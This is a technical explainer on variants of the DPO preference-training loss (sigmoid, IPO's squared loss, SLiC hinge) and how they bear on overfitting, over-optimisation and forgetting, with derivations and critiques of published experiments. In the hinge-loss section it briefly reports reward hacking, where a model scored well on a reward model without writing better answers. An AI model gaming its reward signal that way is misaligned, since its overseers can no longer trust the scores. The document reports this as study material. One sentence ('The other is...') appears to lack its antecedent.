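# Variants of the DPO loss: how squared, hinge and supervised terms affect overfitting and forgetting

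## What does the DPO loss do, and what do overfitting and forgetting mean here?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person (or another model) has marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. DPO performed well on the models tested in the paper, which had up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated DPO's summaries of forum posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared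 with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

DPO trains a model by lowering its loss function, a formula that computes a number from the model's behaviour on a pair. Since 2023 researchers have proposed many replacements for this function, including a squared loss, a hinge loss and mixed objectives that add a supervised term. A common reason was the worry that DPO overfits its data or makes a model forget what it could do before. People use both "overfitting" and "forgetting" for several different problems, which are easier to tell apart mathematically.

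### The model before preference training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This product is very small for all but the shortest answers, so the formulas use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

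Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining on a large body of text. Engineers collect prompts with one good answer each, and training raises the log-probability of those answers. Preference training usually comes next. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes preference data as prompts with two answers each, from either the model itself or human annotators. The better answer is called the chosen response, y_w, and the worse one is called the rejected response, y_l.

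DPO also compares the model being trained with a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. The reference is normally the supervised fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for their dialogue experiments, so they made one by fine-tuning a base model on only the chosen responses.

The standard measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference is the KL divergence:

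KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), over answers y that the trained model π produces.

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference gives each 50% while the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence is an average over the trained model's own answers, which DPO never samples.

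### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with an assumption about people. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the scores:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. So if people pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, then under the model they must pick A over C 88% of the time. People's actual choices need not follow this rule. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when they don't, a larger network does not remove the resulting error.

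RLHF takes such a reward and looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

The temperature β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model being tuned can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

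This objective has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's answers, so the whole objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new distribution,

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it in, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). The trained model has no influence on Z(x), and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*. So π\* is the answer: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale.

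Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains no reward and no Z(x), only the probabilities of the two responses under two language models. Put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π\*, and the difference that remains is the margin:

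ρ = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The margin measures how much training has raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(βρ). Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

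DPO loss = −log σ(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

This is the sigmoid loss. It contains no KL term, although the derivation began with one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not act on the model during training.

### The gradient, and one pair worked through

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which the gradient supplies:

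gradient = −β × σ(−βρ) × [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ].

The bracket pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−βρ) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. (The DPO paper's main text gives the weight correctly, but an appendix reverses its sign.) Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without this weight, and on summarisation the resulting model filled its output with repetitions of the word "when".

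Take a single pair at β = 0.1, the paper's default, and let the margin grow.

| Margin ρ | βρ | Predicted preference σ(βρ) | Loss | Weight σ(−βρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2. A margin of 20 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of exp(20), about 485 million. This takes only a small change per token, because the margin is summed over whole responses. If each response is 200 tokens long, the margin reaches 20 when the log-probability rises by an average of 0.05 per token on the chosen response and falls by the same amount on the rejected one.

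The loss is tiny at a margin of 100 and would be smaller still at 200. No finite margin minimises the loss on this pair alone, so training on it continues until somebody stops it. But the weight shrinks as the margin grows, to about one part in 22,000 at a margin of 100, so the pressure on any one pair fades. We would need experiments to measure how much harm the remaining pressure does.

### Three problems that go by the name of overfitting

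Overfitting usually means that a model matches its training data but does worse on other data. In work on DPO, the word refers to at least three different problems, which need to be measured differently.

One is the runaway margin. Wills and colleagues treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which of two answers people prefer, so the ideal value of βρ is the log-odds of the preference. If 80% of people prefer the chosen response, the log-odds are log 4, about 1.39, and at β = 0.1 the ideal margin is 13.9. If everyone prefers it, the ideal margin is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policy then gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β, so the reference model no longer matters for that pair.

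Unanimous labels are common in preference data. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has one label per pair, so every pair is unanimous. Even with three raters who each have an 80% chance of picking the better answer, all three would pick it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). In response to this argument, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO's squared loss, which is smallest at a finite margin. But the argument concerns the ideal solution, and a real network cannot set each margin freely because it shares its parameters across all pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also acknowledge that stopping training early helps.

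Over-optimisation is a separate problem, in which the loss keeps improving while the quality of the model's answers falls. The idea comes from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement, trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels, and optimised against the imperfect one. Pushing the imperfect score too far could lower the gold score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear in 2023 whether it would also over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline late in one of their dialogue runs and left open whether this was over-optimisation.

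A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a hinge-loss method, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual pattern as a hump, with performance rising and then falling as the KL divergence from the reference grows. Someone has to judge fresh answers to detect the fall, because even a large margin on the training pairs does not show whether quality has dropped.

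The remaining problem is fitting wrong labels. Annotators make mistakes, and the flip rate, ε, is the share of pairs whose labels are reversed. The more confidently the model prefers the better answer in such a pair, the more strongly the gradient pushes it towards the worse one. For example, if the model has correctly learned to prefer the answer marked as rejected, and the margin on the pair is −20, the pair's weight at β = 0.1 is 0.88. That is more than seven times the weight of a correctly labelled pair at +20.

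It is not always obvious which labels are mistakes. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people compare the same summaries, the raters agreed only 65% of the time on DPO's against PPO's, which were fairly close in quality, but 87% of the time when one summary came from PPO at a setting that produced much weaker ones. Some of the 35% disagreement in the first comparison is carelessness and some is taste, and a label that records a minority taste is not exactly a mistake.

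### Two problems that go by the name of forgetting

Forgetting can refer to the preference pairs themselves. The margin is a difference, so it can grow even when both responses become less likely. If the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the chosen response to −130 and the rejected one to −150, the margin is 20 and the loss is 0.127. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −90 and the rejected one had fallen to −110, yet the model has become far less likely to write the preferred response. Wills and colleagues note this possibility, which is known in the field as likelihood displacement. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability the two responses lose goes to other responses, about which the pair contains no information.

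In its older sense, forgetting means losing abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) defines catastrophic forgetting as the loss of previously acquired knowledge when a network learns new information. A chat model might lose arithmetic, for example, or the habit of refusing dangerous requests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) warned early on that both DPO and IPO may lower performance on tasks from earlier training stages that have little to do with the preference data. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), DPO and two related methods, KTO and R-DPO, lowered scores on commonsense questions. Some of the failures look more like lost format than lost knowledge, since the models wrote out the content of an option when the test required the option itself, or replied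 that they did not know. The paper attributes the forgetting to overfitting during preference training, which is plausible, but a handful of example responses is weak evidence for it.

More recent papers report less forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) finds that, under matched conditions, DPO causes substantially less loss of capability than instruction fine-tuning, which trains directly on target answers. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the average over six general benchmarks changed by 0.008 during the preference stage, with a measurement error of 0.5. Half of the training data was general preference data, a form of replay (mixing in material from earlier training), and the experiments do not separate the effect of replay from the effect of the loss.

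Models can also forget behaviour learned from preferences. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies models trained with DPO twice, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. The second round cut the average reward margin on the harmlessness pairs from 0.925 to 0.707. This loss was partial, as the model still favoured the harmless answers more often than not. The first round had also harmed helpfulness, leaving the model ranking only 38.1% of the helpfulness pairs correctly.

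Changing the loss can address only some of these problems. The sigmoid, squared and hinge losses all depend on a pair only through ρ. Any of them can limit how large the margin gets, but none distinguishes a chosen response whose probability rose from one whose probability fell less than the rejected response's. A supervised term does, because it acts directly on the chosen response's log-probability, but if the label is wrong, it raises the probability of the worse answer. When arithmetic or refusals are absent from the training data, all of these losses can preserve them only indirectly, by limiting how far the model moves.

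## Why does IPO replace the sigmoid with a squared loss?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed IPO (identity preference optimisation) in October 2023 to keep the margin from growing indefinitely. They argue that the margin grows this way because the sigmoid loss comes from an objective that turns preference probabilities into rewards with no upper limit. They propose optimising the probabilities themselves, which reduces to a squared loss when the data consist of single labelled pairs.

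### A general objective, with DPO as one case

Let μ be whatever produced the answers in the dataset, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′. (The prompt x is left out from here on, since the argument is the same for every prompt.) Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues look for the model that maximises

average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

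where y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. They call this objective ΨPO. It has the same shape as the RLHF objective, with Ψ(p) in the place of the reward, so the same derivation gives its solution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( g(y)/β ) / Z, where g(y) is the average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) over answers y′ from μ.

DPO corresponds to the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ). Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(y ≻ y′) equals σ( r(y) − r(y′) ). The log-odds of σ(z) are z, so Ψ(p) is the reward gap r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. The constant doesn't change which model is best, so ΨPO with this Ψ has the same solution as RLHF and DPO.

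Log-odds magnify differences in probability near 0% and 100%. Going from a 50% preference to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does going from 99% to 99.63%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this may be undesirable, because a tiny gain on an answer that nearly everyone already prefers counts as much as a large gain on a contested one. But their main concern is that the log-odds are infinite at 100%.

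A formula from Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, shows what this does to the KL penalty. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response, then the model that perfectly optimises DPO or RLHF satisfies

π\*(y_w) / π\*(y_l) = π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) × ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/β).

With β = 10, a very strong penalty, a 99% preference multiplies the odds of the chosen response by only 1.6, and a 99.9999% preference multiplies them by about 4. The penalty works well for any preference short of certainty, but at 100% the factor is infinite for every finite β, so the penalty fails completely.

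### Why the data look certain

Few real preferences are unanimous, but they all look unanimous when each pair has only one label. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that the vast majority of preference datasets either used a single rater or published only the aggregated verdict. They warn against treating one recorded vote as a certain preference, because estimating p takes more votes. To compute what a perfectly trained DPO model would do, they needed a dataset with several votes per pair. Even then, whenever all four raters agreed, they had to add 0.001 to the losing side's share to avoid dividing by zero.

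Contradictory labels would make the best margin finite, for example if the same pair came up ten times and two of the ten labels went the other way. But there are so many possible prompts and answers that the same pair hardly ever comes up twice.

RLHF learns from the same labels as DPO, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that its reward model makes it less prone to overfitting. Fitting unanimous labels perfectly would take infinite reward gaps, but in practice the gaps stay finite, partly because engineers regularise the reward model. This underfitting lets the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. If the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, reinforcement learning should multiply the odds of the chosen response by exp(3), or about 20, at β = 1, but by only exp(0.3), or about 1.35, at β = 10. DPO has no separate reward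 model, so it loses this protection.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues cite earlier RLHF work in which regularising the reward model mattered, but they don't run their own comparison. Stopping a DPO run early also makes it underfit, so the contrast may come more from how people usually run the two methods than from the methods themselves.

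*C2-DPO* (2025) gives a different reason to expect a weak penalty. The DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that applies the KL penalty only to the responses in the dataset, not to everything else the model might write. On that reading, the sigmoid loss never included the full penalty that RLHF imposes.

### From win rates to a squared loss

If the trouble is that Ψ has no ceiling, the obvious remedy is a Ψ that has one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take the simplest, the identity function Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. Now g(y) is just the answer's win rate, w(y): the chance that a random person prefers it to a random answer from μ. Writing out the solution for two answers and dividing one by the other removes Z, as it did for DPO, and leaves

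log( π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π\*(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) = ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / β.

The left-hand side is the margin between the two answers. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ideal margin cannot exceed 1/β, even if everyone prefers the same answer. This is the main result, and the rest of the derivation turns it into a trainable loss.

One could treat w(y) as a reward and use reinforcement learning, but that would bring back the reward model and the sampling that DPO got rid of. Instead, IPO looks for a model whose margins satisfy the equation, by minimising the squared error

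average of ( ρ(y, y′) − ( w(y) − w(y′) )/β )², over pairs of answers from μ.

So the square comes from regression. DPO treats each pair as a classification problem, in which more confidence in the right label always lowers the loss, while IPO fits the margin to a finite number. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this loss has a single minimum, at the ideal model, provided that μ and the reference model can produce exactly the same answers. (The solution need not be unique when that condition fails, which matters for likelihood displacement.)

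The win rates are still unknown. The next step replaces them with a single label I(y, y′), which is 1 if the person asked preferred y and 0 otherwise:

average of ( ρ(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/β )².

This works even though the label for a pair averages to p(y ≻ y′), not w(y) − w(y′), because the margin is a difference of two terms, a(y) − a(y′), where a(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). When we expand the two squares, the only model-dependent difference between them can be in the product of margin and target.

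- With labels, this product is a(y) × I − a(y′) × I, leaving out the factor 1/β. Each answer meets random opponents, so a(y) × I averages to a(y)w(y), and a(y′) × I averages to a(y′)(1 − w(y′)). Since y and y′ come from the same source, the total is the average of a(y)(2w(y) − 1).
- With win rates, the product is (a(y) − a(y′)) × (w(y) − w(y′)). This averages to the same thing, because the mean win rate is exactly ½.

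The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, and minimising one minimises the other.

Finally, we can read every labelled pair in either order. With the chosen response first, the margin is ρ, the label is 1 and the target is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the margin is −ρ, the label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two gives

½ × [ (ρ − 1/β)² + ρ² ] = ( ρ − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²).

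The last term is a constant, so we can drop it, and what remains is the squared loss:

IPO loss = ( ρ − 1/(2β) )².

The 2024 conference version of the paper multiplies this by β, which rescales the gradient but leaves the minimum where it was.

At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5. A pair with a margin of 0 has a loss of 25, one with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0, and one with a margin of 20 has a loss of 225. The squared loss pulls the margin of 20 back towards 5, whereas the sigmoid loss would keep pushing it up.

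When each pair has only one label, the observed preference is 0 or 1, so any bounded Ψ can take only the values Ψ(0) and Ψ(1). Its shape in between has no effect, and replacing the identity function with another bounded Ψ gives the same squared loss with a different β.

The other is that the step from win rates to labels assumes both answers in a pair are independent draws from the same source. Some datasets violate this assumption. In Stanford Human Preferences, as Chen and colleagues describe it, one Reddit comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still received more upvotes. Pairs in which the earlier comment got more upvotes receive no label, so comments are not compared with randomly drawn ones. The squared loss still has a finite target on such data, but it no longer estimates the objective that justified it.

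### Two answers

The smallest example has two possible answers, a reference model that gives each 50%, and a population that unanimously prefers the first. Suppose that μ is also uniform. Half the time the first answer is compared with itself, which counts as a 50% preference, and half the time it is compared with the second answer and wins. Its win rate is therefore ¾, and the second answer's is ¼. The difference is ½, so the ideal margin is 0.5/β and the first answer gets probability σ(0.5/β).

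| β | Winner's probability under IPO | Winner's probability under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Under IPO, β plays its intended role from the original objective, where a large value keeps the model near the reference and a small one lets it move away. Under DPO, β does not affect the end point. The last row also shows that a finite margin can still be large. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the two end points are almost the same.

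### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandits, problems with no prompt and only a handful of possible actions. For the three-action problems, their model was three numbers, one per action, which a softmax turned into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps using the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs. They repeated each setting with 10 random seeds, and the results barely varied.

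One dataset contained three pairs, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *a* beats *c*. DPO converged to always choosing *a* at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

The three pairs all have the same target margin, 1/(2β), but the targets conflict: if a leads b by that much and b leads c by that much, then a must lead c by twice as much. IPO therefore cannot reach zero loss, even with only three actions and three pairs. It should end up at the least-squares compromise, which puts a ahead of b by 1/(3β), b ahead of c by 1/(3β), and a ahead of c by 2/(3β). From a uniform reference, the probabilities of a, b and c are then about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 at β = 10, and about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

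Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention but do not analyze another possible dataset, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The three margins must sum to zero, so raising one lowers at least one other, and the sigmoid loss is smallest when all three are zero. DPO, like IPO, would therefore keep the policy at the reference. Even with unanimous labels, then, DPO's margins grow without bound only if some ranking fits the data perfectly.

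Another experiment was meant to show what happens to an action that never wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove its probability to zero at every β, while under IPO the probability varied smoothly with β. They consider this the more common danger in practice, since a large space of answers and a small dataset will leave many answers with one comparison and no win. But the dataset printed in both the preprint and the conference version cannot produce this result. It has two pairs, one where a beats b and one where b beats a. These two labels cancel out, and action c appears in neither pair, so it gets no gradient from either loss. The probabilities should therefore not change, apart from sampling noise.

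This is probably a misprint. If we add a pair in which b beats c, the description fits, because c never wins, nobody compares a with c, and DPO would drive c's probability to zero. IPO would give c a probability of 0.32 at β = 10, 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1. The general point still holds because it follows from the formulas, but the figure in the paper must come from different data than those printed beside it.

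The conference version adds a problem with four actions in which the preferences contain a cycle. Each entry is the probability that people prefer the row's action to the column's.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In one example, action y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1, while y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO picks y4, while DPO picks y1 because its 99% win rate against y2 dominates the log-odds. IPO's choice has the highest overall win rate, 0.69 against 0.50 for y1.

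DPO's choice is harder to reproduce. When every pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks actions by their total wins, as IPO does, so from a uniform reference both losses should choose y4. The general ΨPO formula with log-odds also gives y4, with an average of 0.82 against 0.60 for y1. If the 0.99 were 0.999, that formula would rank y1 first, but the DPO loss itself still would not. Either the table contains an error or the experiment sampled the pairs unevenly. Until we know which, this example is poor evidence that the two losses rank different answers first.

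None of these experiments involves a language model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues leave that to future work, yet they conclude that their minimal experiments are enough to prove IPO better suited to sampled preferences. That claim is too strong, because the experiments only confirm what the formulas predict about the end point of training when every action has its own free parameter and training runs for thousands of steps on two or three pairs. A language model has no separate parameter for each response, and people usually train it on each pair only a few times. Only experiments can show whether it gets near that end point, and tests on language models came later.

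### One target for every pair

The squared loss gives every pair the same target, βρ = ½, whether the chosen response is far better or only slightly better. Rho (2025) objects to this in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of ½ corresponds to a 62% preference. IPO amplifies the signal for pairs whose true gap is smaller than this and dampens it for pairs whose true gap is larger. Rho concludes that a uniform target curbs overfitting on easy pairs but risks being too conservative on informative ones.

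The objection is right about any single pair with a single label, but it may not hold on average. Suppose the same pair appears many times, and a share p of the labels favour one response. The squared loss then averages targets of 1/(2β) and −1/(2β), so the margin that minimises it is (2p − 1)/(2β). The sigmoid loss is smallest at a margin of log(p/(1 − p))/β.

| Share preferring the response | Best margin, sigmoid loss | Best margin, squared loss |
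|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41/β | 0.10/β |
| 80% | 1.39/β | 0.30/β |
| 99% | 4.60/β | 0.49/β |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50/β |

With repeated labels, IPO distinguishes clear preferences from unclear ones without amplifying either. A language model that sees each pair once can still average over similar pairs, so a contested kind of comparison should end up with a smaller margin than an uncontested one, but only to the extent that the model treats the pairs as similar. The table also shows that IPO barely separates a 99% preference from a unanimous one. This is deliberate, since a few labels are not enough to distinguish the two.

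Rho instead trains a reward model first and uses it to weight each pair in the DPO loss. The weights also amplify unclear pairs and dampen clear ones, but by an amount that depends on the pair. Rho reports that on a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter model, this consistently beat DPO, IPO and β-DPO (which adjusts β for each batch), with a lead of about 5% over β-DPO at standard sampling settings. The evidence is limited to one task in one preprint by an independent researcher. The method also brings back the reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid, though Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' account of RLHF's robustness would support using one.

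### When the reference model starts on the wrong side

The margin measures a change from the reference model, not which response is more likely under the trained model. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a model with zero IPO loss still favours it.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −112 and the rejected one −100. At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, so the loss reaches zero when the gap has shrunk from 12 to 7. The rejected response is then still about 1,100 times as likely as the chosen one, and narrowing the gap further would increase the loss.

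Gaps like this are common, partly because people tend to prefer longer responses and every extra token lowers a response's probability. In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured 14 open models on the test set of Anthropic's dialogue data. Every model gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 46% to 47% of pairs. Adjusting for length raised this to between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

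The sigmoid loss has no such ceiling, so DPO can in principle correct any ranking, but in practice it rarely did. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time held-out loss was lowest. Their result for IPO is a proof about zero loss, since they ran their training experiments on DPO and not on IPO.

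It is also debatable whether leaving a pair misranked is a fault. A penalty for moving away from the reference model is meant to preserve some of that model's judgements, and Chen and colleagues find that even perfect RLHF would misrank some pairs. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and the judged quality of the model's answers rose together at first. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while quality fell.

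Chen and colleagues suggest either a larger target or a separate target for each pair, based on how strongly the reference model favours the rejected response. Both would correct more rankings. But separate targets would be largest for the pairs where the reference model disagrees most with the label, and some of those labels are wrong.

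## What does a hinge loss change?

A hinge loss also limits how far training pushes the margin. The loss is zero once the margin passes a threshold, so a pair beyond that point no longer affects training. IPO's squared loss, by contrast, pulls the margin back when it overshoots its target.

### SLiC-HF

The hinge reached preference training before IPO did. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used one in May 2023, the same month that DPO appeared. Their ranking loss is

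max( 0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) ).

Zhao and colleagues set the margin δ to 1, so the hinge loss reaches zero when the chosen response is at least 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The hinge loss doesn't use a reference model, which saves memory. They add a cross-entropy term on a target answer to the hinge loss to keep the model close to its starting point.

The SLiC-HF paper tests its method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 770-million-parameter model first fine-tuned on 117,000 examples. The preference data are 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from other models. One version of SLiC-HF trains on these pairs directly. In the other, the fine-tuned model writes eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, sorts them into pairs.

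| Training | Average words | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More fine-tuning, on the chosen summaries | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| More fine-tuning, on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on the human pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on sampled and ranked pairs | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The judge in the last column is the same ranking model that labelled the sampled pairs, so the bottom row probably looks better than it should. But human raters also favoured SLiC-HF, picking its summary from a set of four 73% of the time across 100 posts, compared with 13% for the human-written one. They also preferred SLiC-HF to an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%, but its summaries were somewhat longer, and the two models were about equal once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length.

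Training on the human pairs directly was less stable. The ranking loss fell as expected, but its threshold did not stop the summaries from getting longer and longer. Zhao and colleagues got their 82.9% by using the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. They suspect the instability came from training on other models' summaries, since the sampled pairs caused no such problem.

### Measuring the margin from the reference model

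Several of the same researchers put the reference model back into the loss a few months later. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, replaced the difference in log-probabilities with DPO's margin:

hinge loss = max( 0, 1 − βρ ).

Winata and colleagues list this form of the hinge loss in their survey's comparison of loss functions. The loss reaches zero at a margin of 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1. IPO's target at the same β is half that.

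Liu and colleagues compared three losses on summarisation and dialogue, again with a 770-million-parameter model. The table covers models trained directly on human preference pairs. It shows how often a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, preferred their answers to the target answers in the supervised data.

| Loss | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| Hinge, with reference model | 66.6% | 22.9% |
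| Hinge, without reference model | 60.5% | 15.7% |

Switching from the sigmoid to the hinge loss lowered scores by about one point, and removing the reference model from the hinge loss lowered them by another six or seven. On summarisation, however, the hinge loss without a reference model scored highest on the reward model used to select checkpoints, at 86.9%, compared with 84.4% for the sigmoid loss and 83.9% for the hinge loss with a reference model. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the trained model scores well on the reward model without writing better answers.

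The source of the pairs could matter more than either choice. When Liu and colleagues trained with the sigmoid loss on sampled pairs, filtered to resemble the output of an ideal RLHF model, the dialogue score rose from 24.0% to 41.0%.

Liu and colleagues also collected human ratings, but the raters only compared answers from models trained with the same loss on different sources of preference pairs, so they never compared the sigmoid and hinge losses directly. With the best source of pairs, average quality scores on summarisation were 4.02 out of 5 for the sigmoid loss and 3.97 for the hinge loss. On dialogue, they were 3.37 for the sigmoid and 3.60 for the hinge. The researchers conclude that the two losses perform similarly, and these scores support little more than that.

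### Logistic regression and support vector machines

Liu and colleagues describe DPO as logistic regression and the hinge version as its support vector machine (SVM) counterpart. Both methods sort examples into two classes. Logistic regression estimates the probability of each class, so every example has some influence on the result, however clear-cut it is. An SVM only fits a boundary with a gap on either side, so examples well clear of the gap have no influence. The examples that do have influence are called support vectors.

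The same difference appears when repeated labels for a pair disagree. Under the sigmoid and squared losses, the best margin grows with p, the share of labels that favour one response. Under the hinge loss, it is 1/β for every p between 50% and 100%, so a 60% majority and a 99% majority give the same margin. Below 1/β, every label contributes a gradient of the same size, so the majority raises the margin. Above 1/β, only the minority's labels contribute a gradient, which lowers the margin again. βρ therefore no longer estimates the log-odds of the preference, and the derivation that connects DPO to RLHF does not hold for the hinge loss.

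If the labels are unanimous, the hinge loss is the same for every margin of 1/β or more. A standard SVM also penalises large weights, because otherwise it could clear any threshold just by scaling up its scores. The hinge loss removes the incentive to push a margin past 1/β, but it has no such penalty, so it doesn't discourage large margins.

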